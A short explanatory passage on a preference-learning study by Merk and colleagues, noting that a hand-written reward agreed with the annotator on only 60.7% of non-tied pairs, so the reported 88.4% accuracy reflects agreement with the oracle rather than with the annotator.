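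The annotator had designed the hand-written reward, yet their choices agreed with it in only 60.7% of the pairs without a tie. Merk and colleagues attribute this to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to express as a reward for single steps. An oracle based on that reward would therefore have disagreed with the annotator on about two in five of these pairs. The 88.4% measures how well the method learned the oracle's preferences, not the annotator's.
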